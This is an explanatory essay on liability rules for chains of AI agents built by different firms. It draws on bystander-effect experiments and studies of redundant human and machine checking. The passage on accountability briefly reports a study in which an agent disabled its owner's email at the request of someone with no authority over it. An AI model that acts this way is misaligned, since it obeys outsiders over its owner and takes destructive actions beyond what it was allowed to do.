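# Does holding every party fully accountable for a chain of AI agents make each one less careful?

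## What it means for several parties to be fully accountable for one agent chain

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out by acting on other systems, for example by searching, sending messages, placing orders or making payments. Many tasks now pass through several agents in turn, which together form an agent chain. Different firms often build and run the agents in a chain. When a chain causes a loss, courts and legislators have to decide which firms are accountable, and one proposal is to hold every firm accountable for the whole loss. The usual worry is that each firm will then leave the checking to the others, just as a bystander at an accident may not help when other people could.

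In a hypothetical case, a company asks a travel firm's agent to book a hotel for a staff conference. The agent picks a hotel, agrees a price and hands the payment to a second agent, run by a payments firm. The payments agent uses a third firm's look-up tool to fetch the hotel's bank details. A fraudster has planted a false account number in the tool's records, so the money goes to that account and the company loses 100,000 dollars.

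The developer in this story is the firm that trained the model both agents run on. The third firm is the tool provider. The travel firm and the payments firm are deployers, since each put an agent to work, and the customer is the user. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of recommendations from Singapore's technology regulator, divides the roles in much the same way.

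Any of these parties could have caught the fraud. The developer could have tested whether its model would pay an account whose holder's name does not match the payee. The tool provider could have verified changes to its records. The travel firm could have required a person to approve the payment, as IMDA recommends before irreversible actions. The payments firm could have compared the names or held an unusually large transfer. Even the customer could have required the agent to ask before paying more than a set amount.

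None of them could see the whole chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how other firms will use them. Users know their own purposes but may not know how the models fail. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a very similar chain, in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's, which calls company Z's. The first agent may pick the others while the task is running, so no human chooses the combination.

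### Three meanings of accountability

The question of who is accountable has already come up with working agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe a group of them for two weeks. One agent disabled its owner's email at the request of someone who had no authority over it. The fault could lie with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the software framework, or the company behind the model. Shapira and colleagues note that the answer depends on the discipline, because psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers study how they should, and lawyers study how a court would rule.

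In the travel case, accountability can mean three things. The first is a duty to act beforehand. The payments firm must screen transfers because screening is part of its role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility and contrasts it with retrospective responsibility, where others judge a person for what has already happened. The second is liability afterwards, the legal form of retrospective responsibility, which determines who pays the customer. The third is a person's feeling of being responsible, such as whether an employee who reviews payments sees the check as theirs to do. Such a feeling can't be measured in software with any confidence, so the nearest equivalent is an agent's behaviour, specifically whether it runs a check that another agent could also run.

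Liability, the ability to prevent a loss, and the feeling of responsibility can easily occur separately. A firm may owe money for a loss that it had no way to prevent, and an employee may feel responsible for a step that no contract mentions. The proposal to hold every party fully accountable is mostly about liability, while the worry that it makes each one less careful is mostly about how responsible people feel and how much firms spend on precautions.

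### Who pays under each rule

"Fully liable" has at least two meanings, and in the travel case the difference between them is $300,000. Suppose a court finds the four firms (developer, tool provider, travel firm, and payments firm) equally at fault and the customer blameless.

Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the customer must collect 25,000 dollars from each of the four. If one firm cannot pay, the customer loses that 25,000 dollars.

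Joint and several liability lets the customer demand the whole sum from any one of the firms, but collect it only once. Suppose the customer picks the payments firm, which has the most money, and it pays 100,000 dollars. It then has a right of contribution, which *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) defines as a claim by a defendant that has paid more than its share against one that has paid less. The payments firm recovers 25,000 dollars from each of the other three and bears the remaining 25,000 dollars itself, as it would under proportionate liability. Each firm was fully liable to the customer, but because of contribution none bore the full loss. Without it, the payments firm would bear the whole 100,000 dollars and the other three would pay nothing.

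A full-loss rule goes further by making every firm actually pay 100,000 dollars. Cooter and Porat (2004) analyse such a rule under the name "strict total liability" in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*. The payments total four times the harm, so lawmakers would also have to decide where the surplus goes.

| Rule | Each firm finally pays | All firms pay | Customer receives if the tool provider has no money |
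|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 25,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Joint and several liability with contribution | 25,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Full-loss rule (customer compensated once) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

Joint and several liability is mainly for the case in the last column, where the tool provider is judgment-proof, meaning it is too poor or too small to pay what a court would award, or too hard to find. The customer still recovers everything, and the remaining firms cover the tool provider's quarter.

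Each of these rules can be combined with either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however much care it took. Cooter and Porat illustrate the difference with a factory whose smoke causes harm of 150. Filters costing 15 would remove 30 of that harm, and making fewer goods, at a cost of 10 in lost profit, would remove another 20. Strict liability gives the owner a reason to do both, but negligence gives a reason only to buy the filters, because once they are in place the owner is not at fault, however much the factory produces. By analogy, a negligence rule might get a payments firm to screen transfers without giving it any reason to send fewer of them through long chains of strangers' agents.

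Negligence law also has a gap that matters more for agent chains than for factories. Reed and colleagues observe that a failure can arise from the interaction of choices that were each reasonable. If no firm was careless, none is liable in negligence, so joint and several liability applies to no one.

### Blame does not divide, but many hands obscure it

In his 1985 article "Sharing Responsibility", the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued against the idea that people bear less responsibility when they share it. He argued that people often talk as though each outcome carried a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided among everyone involved. But if two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, neither is less responsible because the other also fired, since what each did, knew and intended is the same as if he had been alone.

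Zimmerman held that this is also true when it takes both bullets to kill. That is more open to dispute, since each gunman then only partly caused the death. But even if this makes each gunman less responsible, it isn't because the other is guilty. He would be no more responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off. In the travel case, any one check would have stopped the payment, so each firm's failure was necessary for the loss. On Zimmerman's view, the tool provider's fault does not reduce the payments firm's.

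This argument is about how much blame a party deserves once the facts are known, and it doesn't predict what the payments firm will do. A manager can accept it and still notice that the firm's expected bill is a quarter of the loss. Or the manager may never have heard it and may think of responsibility as a pie to be divided, as Zimmerman believed people commonly do. The manager would then feel less responsible with each added firm, even though the actual responsibility does not shrink. Payments don't track blame in Zimmerman's sense, because compensation normally has to add up to the victim's loss and blame has no fixed total. If payments did track blame this way, the law would look roughly like the full-loss rule.

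In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He did not conclude that nobody is responsible. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues against the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the excuse works for one official, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Each of the four firms in the travel case could offer a version of this excuse by pointing to a check that another firm should have run.

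Thompson warns that when everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it", but he does not test this prediction. He proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that they can be blamed if they fail to do so. In the terms above, he addresses uncertain liability after the event by making duties clearer beforehand.

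### Four routes to less care

Thompson warns about parties becoming less careful but does not say how this would happen. It could happen in at least four ways, and a change in the law that prevents one may not prevent the others.

The most studied reason a party might take less care is that it expects to pay only part of the loss. Suppose that one booking in a thousand goes wrong as the conference booking did, so that the expected loss is 100 dollars a booking, and that a 60-dollar check would always catch the fraud. The check is worth having, but if all four firms would share the bill equally, each expects to pay 25 dollars, and none will spend 60 to save 25. Dillbary (2013) uses these numbers in *Tortfest*, for four bystanders with a duty to rescue, to explain what legal economists call dilution of liability. With fifty bystanders, none would spend more than 2 dollars.

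Joint and several liability with contribution does not prevent this as long as all four firms are at fault. A full-loss rule does, because each firm then faces the whole 100 dollars and gains by spending 60 to avoid it. Cooter and Porat get the same result for factories that can each spend 25 to prevent 50 of harm. With five factories, proportionate liability saves a careful one only 10, while the full-loss rule saves it 50. But they reject the rule because each of the five would owe 500 while doing 100 of harm, and far too few factories would open. A small tool provider that earns a few cents per call might well leave the market for the same reason. Cooter and Porat instead propose charging every firm only for the total harm above an acceptable level.

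Dilution also depends on whether liability requires negligence. Kornhauser and Revesz model two firms that dump waste in one landfill. If one firm keeps to the legal standard and the other dumps more than it allows, only the careless firm is liable, and under joint and several liability it pays for all of the extra damage. A firm therefore never gains from carelessness, provided that the court has set the standard at the right level and both firms are solvent. Under proportionate liability, the careless firm pays only a fraction and the victim bears the rest. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect, and both are too weak because the other firm bears part of the cost of one firm's extra dumping.

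This is consistent with the bystander example because the situations differ. Waste from each firm adds up, so it makes sense to ask every firm to hold back. But one rescue is enough, and a law that required all four bystanders to spend 60 dollars each would require 240 dollars of care to prevent 100 dollars of harm. Dillbary reports that earlier writers therefore recommended putting the whole liability on one party who stands out, ideally the one who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

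Reliance on others' checks is a separate problem, and making a firm liable for more of the loss does not solve it. If the payments firm believes that the travel firm will catch the fraud, it gains nothing by spending its own 60 dollars on a check, whether it stands to lose 25 dollars or 100. Economists call care a substitute in such a case, because one party's care makes another's less useful. Care can also be a complement, as when comparing names before a transfer works better because the tool provider keeps accurate names on file. It is sensible to rely on a good check further up the chain, but dangerous to rely on one that nobody ran. Reed and colleagues describe how commercial confidentiality keeps much of what each firm knows from the next, so firms will often be guessing whether a check was done.

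A firm may be willing to run the check but not know that the check is its job. In Dillbary's example, a court could make the tallest bystander solely liable, but that fails if the bystanders cannot tell who is tallest. Choosing the blue-eyed bystander fails if several have blue eyes or none do. Agent chains are prone to this problem because, as Srinivasan notes, a deployer may not know which other agents its own agent called. IMDA warns that the number of parties can diffuse accountability and advises deployers to set out each party's obligations by contract, though this helps only between firms that have a contract with each other.

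Finally, some parties do not expect to pay for all the harm they cause. A tool provider with 5,000 dollars in the bank loses at most 5,000 dollars, whether the court awards 25,000 against it or 100,000. The missing logs that Srinivasan describes have a similar effect on richer firms, since a customer who cannot show which agent caused the harm may collect from none of them. Carelessness can also spread. In the landfill model of Kornhauser and Revesz, when one firm has no assets, joint and several liability leaves its partner facing the entire bill. A rich partner then takes more care, but one whose assets fall below a certain threshold behaves as though it had none either. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. Proportionate liability lowers the threshold by reducing the partner's bill, so firms of middling wealth take more care under it than under joint and several liability.

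### Less care by each, more harm overall

In all four routes, some party takes less care. This doesn't necessarily mean that more harm gets through or that society is worse off.

Dillbary compares harm with the cost of precautions in an example about campers. Each camper values the trip at 50 dollars and would have to spend 40 on precautions to avoid starting a fire that destroys a 90-dollar cabin. With two campers, each faces 45 dollars of liability, so both take care. With three, each faces only 30, so none does and the cabin burns. The harm is greater, but precautions by all three would have cost 120 dollars to protect a 90-dollar cabin, and the trips together were worth 150.

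Every party can also take less care while less harm gets through. Suppose that the travel firm, working alone, would catch 90 of every 100 frauds, so that 10 reach the customer. Now suppose that four less careful firms check in turn, and each catches only half of the frauds that reach it. The first leaves 50 undetected, the second 25, the third about 12, and the fourth about 6. The four together would do worse than the one careful firm only if each firm's catch rate fell below roughly 44 per cent.

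That arithmetic holds only if the checks fail independently. If all four firms consult the same corrupted look-up tool, they miss the same frauds, and 50 get through instead of 6. Two agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had a similar problem. Both correctly judged that an email was a trick, but both had verified it through the account that the sender claimed to have taken over. If that claim had been true, their agreement would have been no evidence that they were right.

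## Experiments on bystanders in emergencies

In the 1960s, social psychologists tested an idea very close to Thompson's warning. The *New York Times* reported in 1964 that 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man killed a young woman, Kitty Genovese, in a New York street, and that none had called the police. Psychologists have since questioned that account. At the time, preachers and commentators blamed moral decay or the coldness of city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed instead that each witness had held back partly because there were other witnesses.

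### The seizure experiment

To test this, Darley and Latané staged an emergency that students could hear but not see. They recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion about personal problems in college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to keep the discussion anonymous, and the experimenter promised not to listen in. Only one microphone worked at a time, for about two minutes. The other voices were recordings.

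The first voice was a young man's, and he mentioned with embarrassment that he was prone to seizures. The others spoke in turn, and the real participant went last. When the man's turn came again, he began calmly, then grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. After 125 seconds his microphone cut out. The participant could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and reach an assistant at the end of the corridor, and ended the session after six minutes.

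The main comparison was between 52 women who differed in how many other people they thought were listening. Before the fit ended, 85 per cent of those who thought they alone could hear the man went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively. Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually went for help, but more than a third of those who thought there were four others never did. The differences are large, but the samples were small, with only 13 women in each of these two groups.

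The women who stayed in their rooms seemed worried. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought the women had never decided against helping and were still torn when the session ended. Participants in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. If people are this bad at noticing the effect in themselves, a payments firm won't learn much by asking its reviewers whether a second reviewer makes them less careful.

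### Three explanations of inaction

Diffusion of responsibility is one of several explanations psychologists give for bystanders' inaction. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (Vázquez-González, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also lists pluralistic ignorance and the fear of embarrassment. In pluralistic ignorance, each person looks to the others to judge whether something is wrong, sees them doing nothing, and concludes that nothing is. Someone who fears embarrassment may suspect an emergency but not want to raise a false alarm in front of other people.

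All three could occur in the travel case. The payments firm might leave the check to the travel firm. It might take the travel firm's approval as a sign that the payment is sound. Or an employee might have doubts but not want to hold up a large client's transfer over what could be nothing.

The intercom ruled out pluralistic ignorance, because no participant could tell how anyone else was reacting. It did less to rule out embarrassment, and Darley and Latané thought participants were afraid of overreacting and ruining the experiment. But a woman who believed she was the only listener had to face the same experimenter, so these fears cannot easily explain why group size mattered so much.

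The remaining explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term Darley and Latané used for several different reasons for not acting. A listener might feel less obliged to act, expect less of the blame if nobody did, or assume that someone else had already gone for help. Sharing the blame is close to the dilution of liability that Dillbary describes, while assuming that help is on its way is a form of reliance. The experiment does not separate the two, so it cannot show how much of the effect would remain under a full-loss rule, which removes only dilution.

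In one variation, five women heard that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five went for help before the fit ended. This hints that participants weren't relying on whoever was best able to help, since that should have made these five slower than the rest. But five people are too few to settle the question, and as Darley and Latané point out, fetching an experimenter takes no medical skill.

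### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from research between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help when alone, that means about 35 per cent would help with others present. This effect is far smaller than the one in the seizure experiment.

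The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations, when the perpetrator was present, and when the risk of stepping in was physical. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and so more likely to help. In some dangerous emergencies, the presence of others did not reduce helping. Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, goes further, describing a reversal in which more bystanders make intervention more likely when the emergency is unmistakable and it is clear what to do.

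An earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer found that the presence of another bystander reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who sat with someone they believed was another participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

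Fischer and colleagues also found that the bystander effect was weaker when people knew each other and when other bystanders could lend physical support. In the second case, care is a complement, meaning that one person's help makes another's more useful. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were passive actors or were present only virtually.

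If these findings carry over to agent chains at all, most of them are discouraging, because the chains resemble situations without obvious danger, in which people leave the most to others. A payment to a fraudster's account looks like any other payment, the fraudster is not present, and the risk in stopping the payment is annoying a customer. The firms may be strangers whose agents found each other during the task, and they deal with one another only through software.

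### Less help from each person, more for the victim

The experiments described so far measure how readily each person acts, but what matters to a victim is whether anyone does. Darley and Latané noted that if each of *n* listeners independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. If five listeners each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that none of them helps is 0.69^5, or about 16 per cent. The man therefore has about an 84 per cent chance of getting help before the fit ends, almost the same as with one listener who believes she is alone.

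The table applies the formula to the seizure experiment and the experiment with the violent man. The calculation for the second assumes that two real participants would each have helped as often as those who sat with a companion.

| Situation | A person alone helps | Each person helps in company | At least one person in the group helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, two listeners | 85% | 62% | 86% |
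| Seizure, five listeners | 85% | 31% | 84% |
| Small attacker, two bystanders | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| Large attacker, two bystanders | 44% | 40% | 64% |

Having more bystanders can leave a victim better off, about as well off or much worse off, depending on how much less willing each person becomes to help. If a lone bystander would help half the time, two are better as long as each helps more than 29 per cent of the time. With the average effect that Fischer and colleagues found, each would help 35 per cent of the time, so the victim would be slightly better off with two.

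Help may come later when there are more bystanders, even if the chance that someone eventually helps is the same. By 45 seconds into the seizure, there was about a 50 per cent chance that a lone listener had acted, but no chance that any of five listeners had. Such a delay would matter for a payment that nobody can reverse after it clears.

Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Intervening included making calming gestures, standing between the parties, pulling an aggressor away and consoling the victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 per cent.

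On average, 16 bystanders were present at a conflict and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though most conflicts drew some help. If 16 people had each acted independently at that rate, fewer than 2% of conflicts would have had no intervention. The actual figure was about 9%. Some of this gap must come from conflicts with few bystanders, but bystanders who can see one another probably also hold back together, much as several firms miss the same fraud when they consult the same corrupted tool.

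Philpot and colleagues say their study doesn't test whether each person is less willing to help in a crowd, since they did not compare the same people alone and in company. They also did not assign crowds at random, so a fight that attracts more onlookers may also be one that more people want to stop. The cameras covered city centres full of bars and restaurants, which may not be typical of other places.

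Bystanders can also intervene without preventing harm. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, counted 205 spoken interventions by bystanders as a Minneapolis police officer knelt on Floyd's neck in 2020. The bystanders were willing to intervene, but the officers had the power to ignore them. A tool provider that spots a false account number may be in a similar position if it can warn the payments firm but can't stop the transfer. Levine and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 42 incidents on camera in which successful intervention tended to involve at least three bystanders. Breaking up a fight can take several people, whereas one person was enough to fetch help for the seizure.

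### Making people answerable or visible

In the summer of 1972, a researcher's accomplice repeatedly stole a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, compared sunbathers who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings with others who had not. Those who had agreed were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed, more likely to stop it. Moriarty also found that people who had agreed were more likely to step in when the thief took a suitcase in New York cafeterias.

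Someone with a job to do pays attention before anything goes wrong, which matters a great deal when the problem is as inconspicuous as a changed account number. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, used a similar set-up with students sitting alone in a corridor, and concluded from a pretest that a prior promise was "absolutely necessary" for them to intervene. These students had nobody nearby to leave the job to, so being the only person who could act was evidently not enough to make them feel responsible.

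In *Be aware to care* (2012), van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues had participants read requests for support in an online forum, varying how many other people were present and whether something, such as a camera, reminded participants that others could see them. With such a reminder, the usual bystander effect reversed, and people helped more when others were present. Van Bommel's team acknowledged the limits of an online set-up, according to The Psychologist. They later staged a theft of money in front of participants who were alone or with two others, and reported in *Intervene to be seen* (2014) that a security camera altered the bystander effect there too. *When on camera, passive onlooker comes to the rescue*, published by NSCR, the Dutch crime research institute where van Bommel worked, suggests that reputation is an important factor.

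These findings support two different policies for agent chains. Moriarty's finding supports assigning a particular check to a particular firm. It is little evidence for or against making every firm liable for everything, which is more like asking everyone on the beach to watch the radio, and Moriarty did not test that. The camera experiments give more support to broad accountability, because the other people stayed and only the participants' awareness of being seen changed. But that support depends on others being able to find out who did what. When the logs that Srinivasan describes are missing, a firm can formally have full liability while nobody can tell whether it ran its check.

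### From bystanders to firms

The participants in the seizure experiment faced a single emergency and had seconds to react. They had no legal duty to help and paid no damages if they didn't. Firms differ in all these ways, and the question is which of these differences would eliminate the bystander effect.

Time pressure would matter most if inaction were a kind of panic. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) describe bystander apathy in similar terms, as a reflexive reaction in which distress leads people to freeze or withdraw. A firm that spends months designing its payment checks does not freeze in this way, but it may still hold back for strategic reasons. Kyle Thomas and colleagues, whose work The Psychologist summarised, ran an economic game with more than 2,000 online volunteers and concluded that the bystander effect has "a major strategic component". They think people hold back partly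 because they work out what others know and are likely to do. Economists study such reasoning in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if one person makes a sacrifice. If Thomas and colleagues are right, more time to think could make the problem worse.

An experiment with e-mail is closer to office life. In *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022) sent 180 students at the University of Palermo a request from a supposed former classmate, Paola, who needed a professor's lecture slides. Some students saw only their own address in the "To" field, and others saw 14 more. They had 15 days to answer. Among students who got a plain request, 18 of the 50 who saw only their own address sent the slides, compared with 5 of the 40 who saw the other addresses. Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues also describe an earlier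 experiment with 400 students, who were less likely to answer when they knew that others had received the same message. The students in Palermo had plenty of time and no crowd watching them, so the effect evidently can occur without urgency or an audience.

The effect of extra recipients disappeared when the request came in a longer message about altruism and solidarity. Of the students who received that version, 16 of 41 helped when they were the only recipient and 19 of 44 helped when they were one of fifteen. Across both versions, the effect was not statistically significant. The samples are small, and some students may never have opened the message. Paola's request also required students to use their own passwords to download material she could no longer access, so some may have ignored her out of caution.

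Paola would still have done better to write to fifteen people than to one. If each had a one-in-eight chance of helping, as in the plain version, she would have had about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one set of slides, compared with 36 per cent from a single recipient. But suppose a tool provider warns fifteen deployers that its bank details may be corrupt and tells them to stop making payments. In that case, every deployer needs to act. At the same rate, only about two would, and customers of the other thirteen would remain exposed.

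The bystanders had no legal duty to act, which weakens the analogy with firms. If a casual promise to a stranger on a beach changes what people do, a contract or statute that assigns a check to a particular firm should too. A general duty of care that applies equally to all four firms in the travel case is less likely to have this effect, because each firm can still think the check is another firm's job.

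Darley and Latané thought that people felt less pressure to help when others could also hear the emergency, because each would bear less of the guilt and blame. If each firm were liable for the full loss, its liability would not shrink as more firms joined the chain, but it could still rely on the others to take care.

Repetition could make the parties more careful or less. A payments firm that handles thousands of bookings can measure how often the travel firm's check fails and adjust its own, which nobody in the seizure experiment could do. But if only one booking in a thousand goes wrong, an employee who skips the check will nearly always see no harm and may conclude that skipping it is safe.

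The bill for damages also goes to the firm, but the person who decides whether to check a suspicious payment may be an employee with access to a shared inbox. That employee owes the customer nothing and is in much the same position as the students who received Paola's e-mail. A firm that faces the whole loss has good reason to send each alert to one named person. But it would first have to realise that its staff are leaving alerts to one another, and the staff may be as unaware of this as the women who heard the seizure were.

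## Double checks by people and machines at work

In many workplaces, two people are assigned to check for the same errors, whereas none of the women in Darley and Latané's experiment had the job of listening for trouble. Pairs of radiologists read the same mammograms, and pairs of nurses verify the same dose. Both people know that the check is their job, so if they still put in less effort, the reason can't be confusion about whose job it is. Psychologists call it social loafing when a person puts less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone.

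### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. Each person ordered chemicals, changed the coolant in two tanks, and watched an automatic system that reported on a series of reaction chambers. The experimenters told them that the system was reliable but not perfect. To verify one of its 144 reports, a person had to open two readings and compare them with the report.

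Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same system from behind a partition, and learned that only the pair's joint performance would count. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, partners covered 125 reports, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If each partner had worked as hard as a lone operator and chosen reports independently, the pair would have covered about 137. Pairs covered more than lone operators in the first eight minutes, but most of that difference disappeared as lone operators began to check slightly more and partners slightly less.

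That experiment measured how often people checked the automatic system, but not how many failures they caught, because the system never failed. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, added failures in two experiments with a similar task. People who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs caught more failures than one person.

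Telling people that only the team's result counts resembles joint and several liability in a chain with no logs, and giving them individual feedback resembles the same chain with good records. The feedback restored effort without any fine, which suggests that being identifiable matters separately from how much a person would have to pay. But participants in the 2016 experiment received 15 euros or course credit however they performed, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people do when a missed fault costs them money.

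### One check after another

Checks in an agent chain mostly happen in sequence. In the travel case, the payments firm checks the payment after the travel firm, probably knowing that the travel firm has approved it. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 with a simulated quality control of chemicals, which people carried out alongside two other tasks. Cymek (2024) describes the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither checker reduced their effort. When the second checker could see the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right, the second checker verified far less, missed more defects, and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both versions.

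Cymek then tried a task with nothing else competing for attention. Participants searched 320 blurred images that resembled mammograms for a letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E. Sixty people took part in the version where the second inspector did not see the first one's work. Those in pairs searched about as long as those working alone. A lone inspector found 40 per cent of the targets and a pair found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from combining the results of two lone inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, three per session compared with 1.6 for lone inspectors.

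In the other version, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw correct marks on every target for three-quarters of the session. The marks then stopped, as if a good colleague had become tired. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and a pair together found 67 per cent of them.

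This result favours double checks much more than the control-room experiments did, and Cymek thinks the lighter workload may explain the difference. But the result for pairs in this version is probably too favourable. Cymek had scripted the marks, so the second inspectors never saw what their supposed partners had really found or missed. The pair's score therefore combined the finds of two people who could not have misled each other. With real marks, the second inspector might hurry over areas where the first had missed something.

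A partner's record also affects how carefully people check. In an earlier proofreading experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A payments firm would therefore be most likely to check less carefully when the travel firm's approvals had nearly always been sound.

### Looking at a machine's work without seeing it

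An employee who approves an agent's bookings is checking a machine's work rather than a colleague's. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others believed that a robot arm behind a partition had already inspected each board, and they saw its marks. The robot only moved as if it were inspecting the boards, and the marks came from a script. The marks showed every defect for the first three-quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter.

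The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with a mouse, so the experimenters could measure where people looked and for how long. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Both uncovered around 90 per cent of each board and spent about 19 seconds on it at the start and 11 by the end. Both also said they tried hard and felt responsible. Yet people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five unmarked defects, while people working with the robot found 3.3. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people with the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what was in it.

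If they are right, a firm would have to know how many bad payments its staff caught to verify that they are reviewing an agent's work properly. A record showing that they opened every payment and spent 11 seconds on each wouldn't be enough.

The reviewers' inattention did little extra harm because the robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. Assuming that people kept all its marks, the robot and a person together missed fewer than two defects, while a person working alone found some 80 per cent and missed about 19. If people had checked as attentively with the robot as they did alone, they would have missed fewer than one. Their inattention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but the combination still missed only about a tenth as many as a person without the robot.

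Machines do not always have this effect. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls just as fast with a robot partner as alone, although they tended to report less effort. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on people working in teams with AI, also reports that the effect on loafing varied.

### The second nurse

For decades, children's hospitals have required nurses to double-check medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of one such hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared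 information that could influence the second.

The required checks had no statistically significant effect on errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower, which would be a useful benefit, to 21 per cent higher. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence would have helped. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

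For other doses the check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. Nurses may want a real answer when they ask for a check because a dose looks odd, but only a signature when a rule requires the check. Or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

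Simulations suggest how a check can take place and still fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double checks stopped none of the 29 errors that had occurred but not yet reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff typically carried out only one of the seven items in the double check.

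The wider evidence is not much more encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied that the review mainly exposed a lack of good research, and defended the selective use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible, since so few of the checks in hospitals are independent.

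*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of them. Cymek's 2024 experiments found a large advantage for pairs, so two-person checks can work, at least in a laboratory.

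### How far two checkers can slacken

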